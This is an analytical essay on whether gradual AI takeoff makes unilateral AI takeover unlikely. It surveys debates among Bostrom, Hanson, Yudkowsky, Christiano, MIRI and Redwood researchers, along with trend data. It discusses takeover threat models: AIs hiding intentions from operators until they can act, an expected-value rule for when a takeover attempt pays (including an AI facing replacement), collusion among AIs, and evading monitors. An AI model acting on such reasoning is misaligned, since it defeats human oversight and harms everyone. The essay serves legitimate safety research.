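# Continuous takeoff and the crowded-world argument against unilateral AI takeover

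## Takeover, takeoff and where the argument came from

In an AI takeover, AI gains control over the world's important decisions against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. An AI would have taken over if, for example, it commanded the armies and power grids of every large country and no government could switch it off. A trading program that shut a stock exchange for an afternoon would not qualify. People who study AI risk disagree about how likely a takeover is, and much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI will become powerful. According to the crowded-world argument, if capability rises gradually, any AI strong enough to attempt a takeover will probably fail, because it will arrive among many others almost as strong, in a world that has already had to defend itself against slightly weaker ones.

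The argument concerns unilateral takeover, in which one AI system takes over without the help of other systems. All copies of a system count as one, so a takeover by ten thousand instances of the same model, working to one plan in different data centres, would be unilateral. The term excludes a takeover by the models of two rival companies acting under a pact.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If AI outclassed all the world's scientists combined two years after it first matched a competent one, takeoff would have lasted about two years. In a continuous takeoff, each leading system is only slightly more capable than the one before it, but the whole process can be fast or slow. A company that finished a slightly better model every week could go through a continuous takeoff in a year.

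The leader is the most capable AI system in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. If a model more capable than any other finishes training in March and goes on sale in June, it is the leader from March. Lead time is the calendar time a follower takes to reach the leader's present capability. If a rival can first do in September what the leader could do in March, the lead time was six months.

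The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A common example is the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, though readers discussing the summary disagreed about whether it qualified. One thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few more cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside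 the bomb project would have found it hard to do so. This matters for AI because the worry there is usually about one project or one system rather than a superpower.

### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom asked whether a single AI project would ever get that far ahead. His answer depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far ahead of the next project the leader usually is. He looked at earlier technological races, in which, according to Grace's summary, the front-runner was typically a few months to a few years ahead. He classified takeoffs as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries).

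Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, lasts a week, the leader finishes about twenty-five weeks before the rival starts. If takeoff lasts twenty years, the leader is only a fortieth of the way through when the rival starts, and other projects will be close behind. No project then has an obvious chance to shut the others out.

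In the middle cases, a rival that starts its own takeoff before the leader has finished may still lose. Progress may accelerate during takeoff, and the same lead time would then produce a wider capability gap (how much more the leader can do than a follower at the same moment). As a hypothetical example, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

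Besides speed, Grace's summary lists how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or confiscate the winner's gains, and how easy it is to stay ahead once ahead as factors that affect the gap. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several would end up in control, makes much the same comparison in terms of power instead of ability. It compares how quickly the first power-seeking system gathers power with the lag before the next such system appears. A system that had gathered enough power would probably stop the others from catching up, so a temporary lead might become permanent.

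Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of his preceding chapter, explains his reasoning. Progress depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, much of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. He also expected improvement to become easier. *Superintelligence 6* describes the argument as unpersuasive and as one of the most controversial in the book. The argument matters because without a short takeoff, comparing the two lengths gives no reason to expect a single winner.

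### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about this before the book appeared, in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later published together as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI very quickly improving its own capabilities.) Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and keeps nearly all of the improvements to itself. It plans to repeat this process until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

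He then offered the nearest real case he knew. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in a single demonstration. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. His tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If so, a project that isolates itself to protect its lead loses access to most of the insights it needs to stay ahead.

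Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of the factors that let one competitor pull away from the rest, and added some of his own. The most important here was recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought recursivity and the tendency of earlier wins to help bring later ones explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also suggested a better name for the question, "Local vs. Global Takeoff". In a local takeoff, one project grows much faster than the economy around it, while in a global takeoff the whole economy speeds up and every project buys, copies or steals from the others.

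Engelbart's failure is decent evidence about what a small team can do with better tools. It is weaker evidence about tools that can invent things themselves, which Engelbart's could not, so it does not refute Yudkowsky's main point. Hanson's historical claim is harder to dismiss. He observed that farming and industry had produced winners that were much less dominant than those among the earliest forms of life, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily between competitors.

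Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued Hanson's side in the discussion of Bostrom's book. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, he wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it to itself, and because a small group with a modest advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that a project might need less than that, since it might only have to overcome the world's armies, or might steal instead of producing. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft works only if the thief is better at stealing than everyone else is at preventing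 it.

He allowed one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could hold 90% of them after the revaluation. He thought this unlikely, and it would require that the rest of the world had failed to anticipate the change.

### What the world looks like beforehand

Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* shifted the dispute to the years before superintelligent AI exists. He wrote that he and his opponents mostly agreed about what such an AI could do, but disagreed about what would happen before then. He expected AI to have already transformed the economy by that point, and proposed testing this claim by how fast world output doubles. Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's history of the debate, that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about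 a one-in-three chance.

His basic case is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will generally build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would also be almost as useful in business and in war. He concludes that transformative AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He was willing to grant the first step in some sense, but thought it added little to the argument. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the same pile was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. He disputed the second step because a precursor may contain 95% of the later system's technology without having even 10% of its effect.

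He gave three reasons. First, small technical changes can bring large gains in performance, as when the Go-playing program AlphaGo broke the trend in its field with very little new in its methods. Second, the environment can contain thresholds, so two systems of nearly equal ability might behave in completely different ways. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would do well to wait, while one that could hide everything could act. Third, an AI able to redesign itself could pass through the intermediate stages before anyone had put them to use. Christiano had already answered this last point in his essay, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

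Much of the exchange concerned chimpanzees. Chimps have most of the brain machinery that humans have but almost none of the effect on the world, which looks like a counterexample to Christiano's second step. He answered that evolution never selected chimps for technology or science, so those abilities lay unused until a small change released them, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage and will not leave such gains unused. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of it, so he concluded that some modest changes in design must bring ability in many fields at once. Alexander thought the comparison should not carry much weight, which seems right. It shows that a jump of this kind can happen, but evolution is unlike the way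 companies build AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how society adopts new technology. Christiano expected weaker AI to change the world before stronger AI arrived. Yudkowsky expected regulators and institutions to hold back most of that change. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when nearly all the delay is in approval. Weaker systems could then be quite impressive without having changed anything by the time a dangerous one appeared.

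Neither side has conceded. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later restatement of the case for a sudden takeoff, challenges gradualists to name what will hold progress back. It grants that many things might slow progress, but argues that a smooth takeoff needs one bottleneck that lets AI become impressive and then stops it from going much further, even after hundreds of person-years of work.

### From a forecast to a safety argument

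This began as forecasting but became an argument about safety because the length of takeoff relative to the lead also determines what anyone can do about a dangerous AI. Alexander explains that in a sudden takeoff there is little warning, researchers must prepare safety methods without first observing comparable systems, and whoever has the first system controls what follows. In a gradual takeoff, the danger becomes obvious before it is overwhelming. Developers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act. Control is spread over many companies and states, which makes it equally hard for any one of them to seize everything or to steer what happens.

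Christiano had already hinted at the defensive side in the 2014 discussion. He wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with the world of that time, because the world was completely unprepared, but that he would be surprised if that were still so once human-level AI looked plausible. By 2019 the view was common enough for Kokotajlo (2019) to summarize it before disputing it. On this view, other projects and AIs will always be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and coalitions will form to counterbalance it.

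Besides the forecast, the safety argument therefore needs people to use the warning they get and weaker AI systems to be of real use against a stronger one. Yudkowsky doubted both. In his commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, he illustrated the first doubt with Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves and in full view. The American drug regulator still kept to its leisurely pace, and the rich countries did not rush to build more factories once they had most of their own vaccines.

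## The crowded-world argument, premise by premise

The crowded-world argument is spread across blog posts, comment threads and book reviews, whose writers do not all draw the same conclusion. Combined, these sources give six premises, which are stated here using two terms. Defender systems are weaker AI systems that others can use to detect or block an attack by the leading system, or to repair the damage. Hardening means making software, infrastructure and institutions more difficult to attack in advance.

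1. AI capability rises without large jumps.
2. The leader is therefore never far ahead of the next-best systems.
3. Those slightly weaker systems are in wide use, and people have used them to harden the world.
4. An AI attempting a takeover has to overcome all of these systems together.
5. The systems, or the people using them, would resist.
6. Earlier and weaker AIs have already made attempts, which failed and taught the defenders something.

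The conclusion is that a unilateral attempt would probably fail, so an AI that can calculate its chances does not make one.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, gave a short version of the argument in 2019. He argued that under continuous takeoff, no single system will be more powerful than all its predecessors combined, including any AIs people use to monitor it. Developers could shut down a system if they noticed it pursuing unintended goals. A reader objected that a system too weak to win would hide its intentions and wait. Barnett replied that some attempts would fail before one succeeded, and that developers would learn from the failures and correct later systems. (He defined an AI that could hide its intentions indefinitely as having already succeeded.) He added that he was not endorsing this as a standard of safety.

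Several later statements of the argument reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that such an AI might struggle against other intelligent beings who do not want any single agent in charge. There are already billions of people, and by then there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents. He also suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously read a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice.

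Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online supplement that people would not know how to steer these agents, which could coordinate with one another and exclude humans. Kraus replies that alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, might not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale.

### From small steps to a failed attempt

Small steps in capability do not guarantee a small lead. Suppose a company finishes a slightly better model every week while its nearest rival is six months, or twenty-six steps, behind. The company's model from last week is nearly as good as this week's, but it runs on the same servers under the same management, and nobody outside the company has used it to strengthen their defenses. Continuity makes it likely that almost-as-capable systems exist somewhere. For the crowded-world argument to hold, other people must also have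 these systems, which depends on how companies release their models and how closely they follow one another.

Another difficulty with Barnett's comparison with the sum of earlier projects is that some kinds of power add up better than others. Ten companies with a thousand chips each have ten thousand chips in total, but if a thousand systems all miss the same flaw in a program, pooling them will not find it. A takeover attempt fails if the leader's capability gap is smaller than the required margin, which is the gap at which it could defeat everything opposing it. Premise 1 gives some reason to expect a small gap, but it does not show how large the required margin is. That margin might be enormous for fighting a conventional war and slight for breaking into a computer network.

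The last inference, from "would fail" to "does not try", needs an assumption about what the AI stands to lose. Let *W* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, *S* the value of carrying on as it is, and *F* the value of a failed attempt. If its chance of success is *p*, it does better by trying when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*, or *p* > (*S* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

If *F* is zero, an AI that values carrying on half as much as ruling the world should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 50%. If its developers are about to replace it with a model that has other goals, carrying on is worth almost nothing to it, and a 1% chance is enough.

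In his short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that an AI might be risk-averse about resources and so prefer a guaranteed salary to a gamble on getting everything. Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a survey of the book's reception, finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence would accept so poor a bargain. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, objected that risk aversion favours obedience only when obedience is safer. An AI that trusts people not to shut it down or replace it is also taking a risk. The crowded-world argument is mostly about the period when AIs are moderately capable and face good security, and for those AIs the salary may well be the better choice. But a poor chance of success will not deter every AI, so defenders should expect some takeover attempts and have to be able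 to survive them.

The conclusion is also in some tension with premise 6. If AIs that expect to lose never try, the defenders have no failed attempts to learn from. To keep both, a proponent has to suppose that early systems misjudge their chances, or act without estimating them, and that later systems estimate them well. This is possible, since greater capability brings better judgement, but it means that defenders may stop getting failed attempts to learn from at about the time the attempts become dangerous.

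### A strong version and a weak one

People who appeal to a crowded world may be defending either of two claims. The strong claim is that a takeover attempt by any single AI would fail. The weak claim is that unilateral takeover is less likely than it would be if a superintelligence appeared in today's world, and that people have more options before a superintelligence arrives.

The strong version needs premises 2 to 5: the leader stays close to its rivals, the rivals are widely used against it, the takeover has to get past them, and they or their users resist. These premises must hold throughout takeoff, because a takeover could succeed during any period when one of them fails. Premise 1 only supports the claim that the lead stays small, and a treaty that forced companies to share their best models might support it equally well. A proponent could give up the record of failed attempts and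 still expect the defences to hold, but with less confidence, because nobody would have tested them against a real attacker.

The weak version requires much less. It needs only a period when AI is roughly as able as skilled people but not yet far beyond them, and it needs people to do something useful with that time. Even if the leader were a year ahead of everyone else and half the defender systems were useless, the risk would still be lower than without that period and the work done in it. Each of the remaining premises lowers the risk further to the extent that it is true.

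The weak version does depend heavily on how long takeoff lasts. A continuous takeoff that was over in six weeks would leave nobody time to do much. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives odds on a related interval, the time between artificial general intelligence (AI of about human ability across the board) and an AI that could advance technology by a century's worth in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He puts a 25% chance on less than two years, 50% on less than ten and 75% on less than fifty.

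### Several years with human-level AI

MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues against expecting such a period. It says that in board games and protein structure prediction, AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

MIRI staff debated the claim at length in 2025 with researchers at Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood objected to a sentence in the essay saying that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it vastly better than any human. He thought this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among others, and true for Go only under a contrived definition of playing it. A commenter on MIRI's side agreed that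 the sentence was hyperbolic, noting that chess programs took about forty years to go from comparable with humans to seriously superhuman. He proposed saying instead that once AIs can compete with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years.

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, replied that this modest rewording makes the case for takeover considerably more complicated. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, everyone will already see that AI is a very big deal when superintelligence arrives. Researchers can use the human-level systems to work on alignment, and can study them to learn when serious misalignment occurs and which remedies help. Companies can use them to guard against stronger systems, or for jobs they would not trust a superintelligence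 to do. The human-level AIs may themselves be dangerous, but Shlegeris thinks people can probably control them, unlike something far more intelligent.

The MIRI commenter asked whether a three-year window would change the overall lesson. One of the critics answered that it made takeover seem about a third as likely, which would reduce a 60% risk to 20%, for example. The critic gave no calculation for this figure. It is a personal judgement, useful mainly for showing how much some researchers think the window matters.

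Greenblatt expects the benefit to come mainly from a period in which AIs aren't scheming and can take over alignment research. He gave about a 60% chance that, in the great majority of situations, AIs won't scheme against their developers until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. He gave roughly a 35% chance that this happens and that people also use the time to hand alignment research over to AIs successfully. Very little of this involves a crowd of weaker systems fighting off a stronger one, so it could happen even if the strong version of the argument were false.

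Another commenter on MIRI's side thought the other side was too confident about what the window would look like. The commenter also thought the hopes for using it (AI-assisted alignment research, better tools for reading an AI's internal workings, a pause at the last moment) would probably fail for the same reasons, so having many of them gave less protection than it appeared to. Yudkowsky also joined the exchange and denied that gradual progress removes the need to succeed at the first critical attempt. He compared gradual progress to raising a baby dragon that will one day be able to burn down the city.

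The point about correlated failures is a good one. If five plans each have a one-in-five chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or fail together. Even 20% is enough for the weak version of the argument, which requires only a better-than-zero chance.

Soon afterwards Shlegeris (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he says that concluding "everyone will die" requires a further premise, either that the world will still look like today's when superintelligence arrives or that the differences will not matter. Shlegeris relied on the first premise himself until about five years before the review, when he began to change his mind about takeoff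 speeds. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares now rely on the second and hardly defend it. Mowshowitz, who is much more favourable to the book, complains that Shlegeris does not say what the differences will be, though he too sees a period with AIs between ordinary and brilliant human ability as a major source of hope. He expects that period to last years rather than decades, and thinks even months could help a great deal if people used them well.

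### Whether the danger requires a jump

The weak version came under more direct attack in an exchange between Clara Collier and Max Harms. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the same book, Collier argues that the book's call for strict international monitoring of AI chips rests on a very particular scenario, in which a single superintelligent AI appears that other systems can neither monitor nor counter. She writes that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get a superintelligence right, because what they learn from existing systems will carry over to later ones.

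Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies that the book's argument needs neither a sudden jump nor a single AI. The book's story is deliberately about an AI that cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, and the book mentions that the story could have been about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to act together. Harms also denies that weaker systems give humanity extra chances. He argues that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so experience with an AI that tries and fails is only practice on an easier problem. He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth, where engineers already know a lot about spacecraft but may still get only one chance.

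Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She withdrew her suggestion that the book depends on the kind of foom Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated. She still thought its story needed a radical break between the dangerous AI and its predecessors, because its AI, Sable, acquires the ability and the desire to escape during a single night's computation. Other commenters disputed this reading. One pointed out that even in a perfectly continuous story, some AI has to be the first whose plan works, and the same plan will have failed or never got started with a slightly weaker AI.

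Her better reply is that Harms's definition of a misaligned superintelligence already includes the capability to take over the world. Whether any given superintelligence has that capability is a separate question, and she thinks the answer depends on both the AI and the world it faces. There may be a very wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but still cannot take over single-handedly. What happens in that range depends on how people respond, including those working with other AIs.

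This seems right, and it is the idea behind the required margin. If defences improve along with the leader, so does the ability needed for takeover, and the first AI whose plan works may come much later than it would in an unprepared world. Harms is right that somebody has to face that AI without having faced one like it. But he has not shown that it must come soon, or that the preparation will make little difference when it does. His thousands of waiting AIs pose a different threat from unilateral takeover. They would be the defender systems changing sides, which is a failure of premise 5.

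Mowshowitz also objects, crediting Harms, that having several similarly powerful AIs makes things more dangerous, because their developers are racing one another and so have less margin for error and less to spend on safety. The strong version of the argument needs both a small advantage for the leader and serious effort on hardening. If he is right, the condition that keeps the advantage small also reduces that effort.

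Collier was claiming less than Harms thought. She explained that, in her view, gradual progress gives a strong argument that we *might* be fine, and a book claiming certain doom has to address that argument. She would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies.

Other people who make the argument also rate the danger as serious. In the exchange over *The Problem*, Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%. MacAskill is more optimistic, putting existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%, though he expects AI to speed up its own development considerably. Neither figure is limited to unilateral takeover, so both can include several AIs acting together. In his review of the book, Shlegeris says that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that many require every company with a dangerous model to carry out its safety measures competently. He also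 sees substantial risk from AIs that are not wildly superintelligent, which people might deliberately put in control.

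## What "continuous" means and whether AI progress has been continuous

People use "continuous" for at least four different claims, which is partly why Collier and Harms disagreed about whether the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a jump. The word can mean that capability rises smoothly over time, as in a continuous takeoff, or that it rises smoothly as developers spend more on computing and research. It can also mean that AI's effect on the economy grows smoothly, or that the ability to take over the world does, so that an AI with a 5% chance of success appears well before one with a 50% chance. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

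Progress that is smooth relative to resources can still jump over time if a developer suddenly spends much more. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds ten points to a model's score on some test. If developers use ten times as much computing every two years, the score rises five points a year. If one company then uses a thousand times as much as anyone before it, the score rises thirty points at once, even though the relation between computing and score has not changed. Barnett guessed in 2019 that something like this explained AlphaGo, because its developer, DeepMind, had probably invested far more in Go than any rival. He expected much smaller funding gaps for economically useful systems. A reader pointed out that very few groups were then aiming at general AI, and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them.

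Barnett gives generative adversarial networks, a method of generating images, as an example of progress that was continuous but fast. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones, though each paper improved only a little on the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the dispute, uses "discontinuous" only for a sudden step in capability or in its rate of growth, so a steep but unbroken trend does not count.

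Continuity also depends on which systems one compares. A single training run takes a model from random numbers to something resembling human ability in a few months, but later gains have come from successive finished models. If one run took a model from useless to superhuman, its progress during training might be smooth, but the takeoff would not be continuous because the finished system would be far ahead of its predecessor.

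### World output as a test

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows at about 3%. Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, was probably one. The records are sparse, but it seems unlikely that output had doubled in the preceding 24,000 years.

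*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI could fail the test. AI might grow rapidly from a tiny share of the economy and have little visible effect on total output until shortly before it dominates.

A reply to that post, apparently by Christiano, works out the boundary between slow and fast takeoff if AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at one unit and AI output grows at a constant rate. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from one unit to three, which takes the total from two to four. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from about an eightieth of a unit to one, so the total almost doubled. Any growth in human output would complete the doubling, so takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples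 every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half a unit. The economy has grown by about 50% in the preceding four years, so takeoff counts as fast.

The reply's writer had raised his estimate of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to anything like the sudden invention of teleportation. He expected growth to be slower than in the simple sum, because people and AI would produce more together than separately, which would bring economic gains earlier, and because new computers would take time to build. But AI companies might put most of their AI labour into AI research, so progress could accelerate while AI was still a small part of the economy.

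Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that we should focus on when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, rather than on output. That loss could come years before or after growth picks up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be cheap as a political faction's hidden adviser. New products need factories and have to compete with established firms, so a war or a political takeover can sometimes be quicker. European empires directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, but world growth did not accelerate much until about 1850.

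He proposed judging takeoff by conditions in the period before people lose control. These include whether smaller failures have given warning, whether the AIs differ from one another, whether many people are alarmed, whether progress is spread over many projects, and whether the world has already become strange. The crowded-world argument depends much more directly on these conditions than on economic output. Output has the advantage that economists already measure it, but official figures would barely distinguish a large fall in prices from a far larger one. If AI made half of what people buy ten times cheaper, the same basket of goods would cost 55% of its old price, and if it made that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost about 50%.

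In 2025, Shlegeris started a discussion that bears on whether we are in a slow takeoff. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been very wrong about how AI would move through the range of human ability. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent "village idiot" to an apparent Einstein. Another participant replied that takeoff had not begun by Christiano's test, because world output had not yet doubled in four years and AI had had no discernible effect on it. Someone else thought takeoff had begun, with systems that were better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. The reply was that this would then be a fast takeoff, because AI had not yet transformed the world. That seems right, since if superintelligence arrived within the next year or two, the takeoff would be fast by the economic test despite years of gradual improvement.

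### Jumps in earlier technologies

The research group AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends in about 21 areas of technology for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). For each new data point, the researchers extended the previous trend and calculated how many years early the new value arrived. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by two units a year. If it is now at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

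The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. They called it robust if they judged it to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Catching up after a delay did not count, so a trend has no discontinuity if a century passes without progress and all the expected progress then arrives at once (AI Impacts, 2019).

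*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 substantial discontinuities across 38 trends, 14 of them both large and robust. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 12 had at least one that was large and robust. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first atomic bombs, caused the large, robust ones. On average, about 14% of the progress in a trend came from such jumps. The researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

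Only two of the trends, image recognition and chess, concerned AI. Neither had a substantial discontinuity, but two trends are too few to settle much, and the image-recognition trend covered only a few years.

The number of discontinuities depended heavily on what was measured. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. They greatly increased what a single aircraft could destroy, but it is not clear that they made explosions cheaper.

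Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed relatively sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden jump would be a reason to expect further rapid progress, which would leave defenders less time to recover.

### Thresholds

Gradual improvement produced some of these jumps. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed had no effect on the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner.

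Something similar happened with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so one that can cross an ocean must already be travelling at thousands of miles an hour. Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rocket and aircraft speed could have predicted the jump.

The ability to take over might also depend on thresholds. Hacking is an obvious candidate, because an AI could use the computers it had broken into to attack others. If each captured computer leads, on average, to the capture of 0.9 more, an attack that starts with one computer will capture about ten in total and die out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the attack can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it. A modest improvement in the AI's skill would move the attack from the first case to the second.

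A small gain can also complete a set of skills that only works as a whole. If a plan has ten independent steps that must all succeed, an AI that is 80% reliable at each step completes the plan about 11% of the time. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step completes it about 60% of the time. The change is more abrupt if the AI is 95% reliable at nine of the steps but cannot do the tenth. Learning to do that step as reliably as the others then raises its chance of completing the plan from zero to about 60%.

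Capability could grow continuously while the ability to take over does not. In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum discussion of the reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one commenter suggested that present language models may lack only a few small things, such as running continuously and forming long-term memories. Adding these might make a model start pursuing its goals overnight, even though it would not become smarter that quickly. The original poster replied that this was possible, but that the case for near-certain doom needs it to be highly probable.

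Someone who expects takeover ability to increase gradually can reply that a takeover requires many different skills, including breaking into computers, persuading people, managing money and winning fights. Sudden improvements in these skills would come at different times and average out. Grace had a similar intuition about technology in general. She expected the top speed of Volkswagens to be jumpier than that of all cars, and the top speed of all cars to be jumpier than that of all man-made objects. But she was unsure, because a steep narrow trend can suddenly overtake a broader one, as rockets did.

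The reply works well while an AI is still weak at many of the necessary skills. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the ten steps, its chance of completing the plan is about 0.1%, and making one step certain only raises this to 0.2%. The reply also works when one skill can substitute for another. An AI that cannot break into a network may be able to bribe an administrator, so it has less to gain from a sudden improvement at hacking. The averaging stops helping when the AI lacks only one skill and has no substitute for it.

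A commenter on Barnett's post described the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI in similar terms. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists four abilities that general intelligence still requires: understanding language as people do, building on earlier learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. According to the commenter, Christiano would expect an AI that was good at the first three but poor at managing its thinking to be reasonably capable, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable than an AI good at all four. Evidence from a partly finished system could help settle this, if the tests measure each ability separately.

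### Recent AI progress

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024 and 150 in August 2025. Its latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Progress sped up once during this period. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A September 2026 Epoch data insight gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16. The index has therefore been close to a straight line for the past two years, but the earlier speed-up could still count as a discontinuity under a definition that includes sudden changes in the rate of growth.

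METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

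Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, so the trend is steep even though it is smooth.

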